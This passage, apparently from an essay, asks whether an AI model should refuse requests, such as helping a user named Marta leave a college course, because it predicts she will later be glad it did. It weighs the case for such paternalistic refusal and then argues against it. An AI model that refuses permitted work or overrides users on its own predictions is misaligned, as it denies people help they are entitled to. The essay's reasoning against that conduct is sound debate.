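But Alice's request shouldn't bind her for ever. On the evening itself, the assistant may not be able to tell whether she has permanently changed her mind about her diet or is just tempted. She could deal with this by saying in advance how she can cancel the rule, for example by asking again the next morning. If she didn't, a short delay seems a fair compromise. If she could never cancel it, the assistant would be serving only the preferences she started with, which is the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues warn about.

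When someone has made a request in advance, a prediction can help a little by indicating whether the current situation is the kind they had in mind. Suppose Marta asks her assistant in August not to help her quit, because she expects to be homesick. If she is homesick in November, the assistant could remind her of that request and suggest that she wait a week. If she has injured her wrist and her grandmother is dying, the request no longer fits her situation, and the assistant should help her leave.

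### Refusing help that someone asks for

Suppose instead that Marta made no such request. In November she asks the assistant to help her write to the local college. It predicts that she would be glad to have stayed, and its predictions of this kind are right 86% of the time. It can tell her this and explain why, but it should then help her with the letter.

The assistant's refusal would in one way matter less than her parents' refusal to sign the form, because she could write the letter herself. But her parents are responsible for her and will have to live with her if they are wrong, while the assistant has no such responsibility. Its refusal would matter more if she had no other way to act, for instance if the local college accepted applications only through AI agents.

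The assistant may have other reasons to refuse a request, such as danger to someone else, but those don't depend on whether the user will be glad later. A tutor that withholds answers serves an aim that the student or her school has already chosen, so it doesn't rely on later gladness either.

### Could a good enough predictor overrule people?

Parents, teachers and doctors already impose hardships, often on little more than a hunch. Suppose a predictor were built from trials that followed both people who went through a hardship and people who were spared it. It is designed to flag only people who would be glad to have gone through the hardship and would have regretted being spared, counting only reasons they already accept. If 60% of people fitted that description, and the predictor had 95% sensitivity and specificity, 97% of its flags would be right. Its prediction of whether Marta's year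 would be worth the misery might well be more accurate than her own.

Ignoring such a predictor would also harm the people who would have gained from a hardship, and they would never find out. An assistant that always gives people what they ask for is not neutral, because they may become unable to manage without it and be perfectly content that way. If the hardship is small and reversible and the benefit is large, as with an hour of practice before an exam, insisting on the student's permission can seem almost fussy.

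No system tested so far predicts nearly this well, and for most hardships nobody has run the necessary trials. But even a predictor this good would not obviously justify overruling anyone, because the assistant could show people the evidence. If the evidence is strong and rests on reasons they already accept, it will persuade many of them without force. Force changes the outcome only for those who see the evidence and still refuse. Some of them may be too frightened or exhausted to do what they believe is best, but they could have asked beforehand for someone to hold them to it. Others may know something about themselves that the predictor doesn't take into account, and their refusal is a reason to doubt the prediction.

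This reply works less well for children, who may not understand the evidence or think to ask in advance. But their parents or teachers then make the decision, and they can weigh the prediction alongside everything else they know about the child. They can also change their minds in February if the child is getting worse.

An AI system would also make mistakes on a much larger scale than Marta's parents, who could be wrong about only one girl. If a million people in her position used the same assistant, and 60% of them would be glad later, the 95% predictor would wrongly predict gladness for 20,000 people, and the 80% predictor for 80,000. Some groups might be misjudged more often than others. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. Park and colleagues narrowed those gaps by giving the model interviews and surveys as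 well as demographics, so the unfairness may be fixable, but only for people willing to share a lot of personal information with an AI.
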